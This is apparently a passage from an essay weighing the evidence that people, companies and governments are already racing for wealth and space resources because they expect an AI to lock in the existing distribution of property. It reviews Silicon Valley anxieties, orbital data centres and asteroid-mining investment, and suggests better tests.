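There is little evidence that anyone is already racing for resources because they expect an AI to protect what they hold. The most direct sign is a popular phrase about having only a few years left to "escape the permanent underclass". *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* describes this as a worry of well-off people in Silicon Valley, and the epilogue's critic thinks it is already affecting how people behave. Both are impressions of a small social circle, and people who repeat the phrase may not have changed jobs, saved more or taken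 extra risks because of it. Most of those who worry also seem to expect ordinary property law to survive, rather than an AI built to enforce it.

Companies are investing in space. Leicht's *Escape velocity* describes work at Google, SpaceX and Nvidia on orbital data centres. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* reports that two asteroid-mining companies, Karman+ and AstroForge, have raised tens of millions of dollars. But orbital data centres could be profitable without any freeze, and tens of millions would be very little for a company that expected to own the asteroid belt.

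Better evidence would come from checking whether people who expect AI to freeze the distribution of wealth save more or take bigger risks than similar people who don't. Governments would show signs of racing if they paid for claims they couldn't use for decades, or rewrote space law shortly after serious talks about a protective AI began. No such talks have begun, so the absence of a rush today is only weak evidence about what would happen if they did.
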